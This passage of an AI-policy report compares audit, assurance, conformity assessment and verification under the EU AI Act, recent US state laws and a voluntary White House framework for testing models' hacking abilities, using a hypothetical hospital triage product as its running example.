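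Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which is responsible for the model, and a national authority, which is responsible for the product. The AI Office would normally supervise both if one company had made them, but the amendment excludes medical devices from that arrangement. Someone investigating a missed heart attack might have to ask two authorities for the records.

### Audit, assurance and conformity assessment

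In AI policy, people often use "audit" and "assurance" as though they meant the same as "conformity assessment". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, distinguishes the three in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024).

An audit evaluates a system's performance, or the process behind it, against transparent criteria. NTIA notes that an audit may check only the claims made about a system, or may examine the system regardless of any claims. A conformity assessment is narrower and shows that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Such work produces assurance, which is justified confidence that a system operates in a trustworthy way and as its maker claims.

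NTIA acknowledges that companies can audit themselves, but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. By that standard, only some conformity assessments under the AI Act are audits. A vendor of hiring software can assess its own product and truthfully announce that it "passed the EU conformity assessment", though most customers would probably assume that an outside inspector had checked it.

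The two kinds of audit can also give opposite results. If the triage vendor claims only that its product "supports English", an auditor who checks that claim will approve it, but one who examines the product for the Portuguese hospital probably won't.

### Verification of claims

The August 2026 study *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses "verification" to mean checking claims about a model. It counts verification and evaluation together because laws and guidance often combine them. The study covers the EU and 19 countries and territories that have no developer of the most advanced models, so it excludes the United States and China.

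The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six were in binding law, and two of those applied to the company that built a model: Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework law on AI. Ninety provisions allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and thirty allowed an independent third party. Most of the provisions that called for testing didn't specify which benchmark to use or what would count as failing. Uplift tests appeared in two provisions.

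These counts measure how much officials have written, not how well anyone follows it. Guidance can have more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Even so, the study found public bodies for evaluating AI in 11 jurisdictions, and only the EU's could act on its findings. If the British institute finds a serious fault in a model, it can publish that but can't make the developer fix it.

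*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these organisations as licensed expert bodies, meant to be independent of the developer, that check whether an AI system meets stated criteria. An organisation's findings would apply only to a particular version, used for a particular purpose in a particular setting, so a finding about the triage product in Portugal wouldn't automatically hold for a hospital in Poland. This restriction is sound, but verification would be expensive if every hospital had to pay for its own, so the paper would require it only for uses with enough at stake.

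Verifiers would need the developer's records of how it built and tested the model. They would also need the hospital's logs, the complaints it has received and the experience of its staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its own automated system and couldn't give the state's auditors complete and timely records. They propose that verifiers write down what they need before they start, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over access. "Insufficient evidence" would be an official finding, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

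Independence depends largely on who chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that wanted a top rating for risky securities could go from one rating agency to another until one gave it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the verifier. Verifiers couldn't sell consulting to the companies they check or earn more for a favourable result. The researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a system, though the ban on consulting would cost evaluators money.

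Access and independence can conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators should see far more than university researchers sending prompts from outside. But they work on terms the company sets, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that they will end up answering the company's questions.

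### American laws and a voluntary test

California's 2025 law SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

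Both laws rely mainly on developers' own descriptions of what they do. The state can punish a company that breaks its published framework or lies about it, which is verification of claims. This gives companies a reason to be truthful, but also to promise little. It is much harder to prove that a developer broke a commitment to "appropriate testing" than a commitment to run a trial with 200 participants.

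Illinois went further in July 2026 by using the word "audit". Its SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them. The law covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not require an audit of the triage product. Kalkar and colleagues also report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI auditors exist yet, so there is no established way to show that an auditor is competent.

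Other states have created verifiers without requiring anyone to use them. California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers. Another California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. If a patient sued over a bad decision, "verified" could then help the vendor in court in a way that "tested" might not.

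Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished a framework in August for voluntary pre-release tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The framework followed an executive order of 2 June, and developers can decline to take part.

| Measure | What a developer must do | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
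| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Mostly the developer's own account |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent opinion on catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | Whatever a developer chooses to have verified |
| White House framework | Nothing | Results of hacking tests, if the developer agrees |

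California's law doesn't require a company to take the White House's tests, and doing well in them doesn't ensure that the company complies with the law. The voluntary framework might still produce better evidence about hacking, because a direct test of what a model can do is more informative than a document about how its developer manages risk. Its weakness is that a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would remove that option by requiring assessments every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce.

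### How exact should the law be?

Lawmakers have good reasons to use flexible terms. A law that required a score of 80% on a named exam would soon become less useful, as popular benchmarks do. The term "state of the art" lets the AI Office expect better tests as researchers invent them, and lets a developer use a method that suits its model.

Weak evidence can satisfy a flexible term. Suppose the law required the triage vendor only to "test the product for safety". The vendor could try 50 emergency cases in English, find no failures and stop. Even if those cases were a fair sample, the product might still miss about 6% of emergencies. If the law instead required the vendor to show with 95% confidence that the product misses at most one in 200 emergencies, it would need about 600 cases without a failure. If the law also required the cases to resemble those of the hospital's own patients, some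 would have to be in Portuguese.

A legal term can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under Article 55. Officials can check this number fairly easily, but it measures how much computing a developer used, not what the model can do. A more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model with less computing. The EU and South Korea partly address this by letting officials apply the rules to models below the threshold.

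A law should probably specify the question, the people the answer has to cover and the uncertainty the evaluator has to report, while leaving the method flexible. The EU left much of this detail to standards bodies, which is reasonable in principle but helped delay the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months. Exact requirements are also hard on small companies, since 600 realistic emergency cases may be a serious expense for them. The amendment lets these companies submit simpler documents, even though their products can miss heart attacks as easily as those of large companies.

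Buyers can require testing without waiting for any of this. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets to require testing before release and again after a major model update. The hospital could put similar terms in its contract now, along with the one-in-200 limit and a requirement to test in Portuguese.
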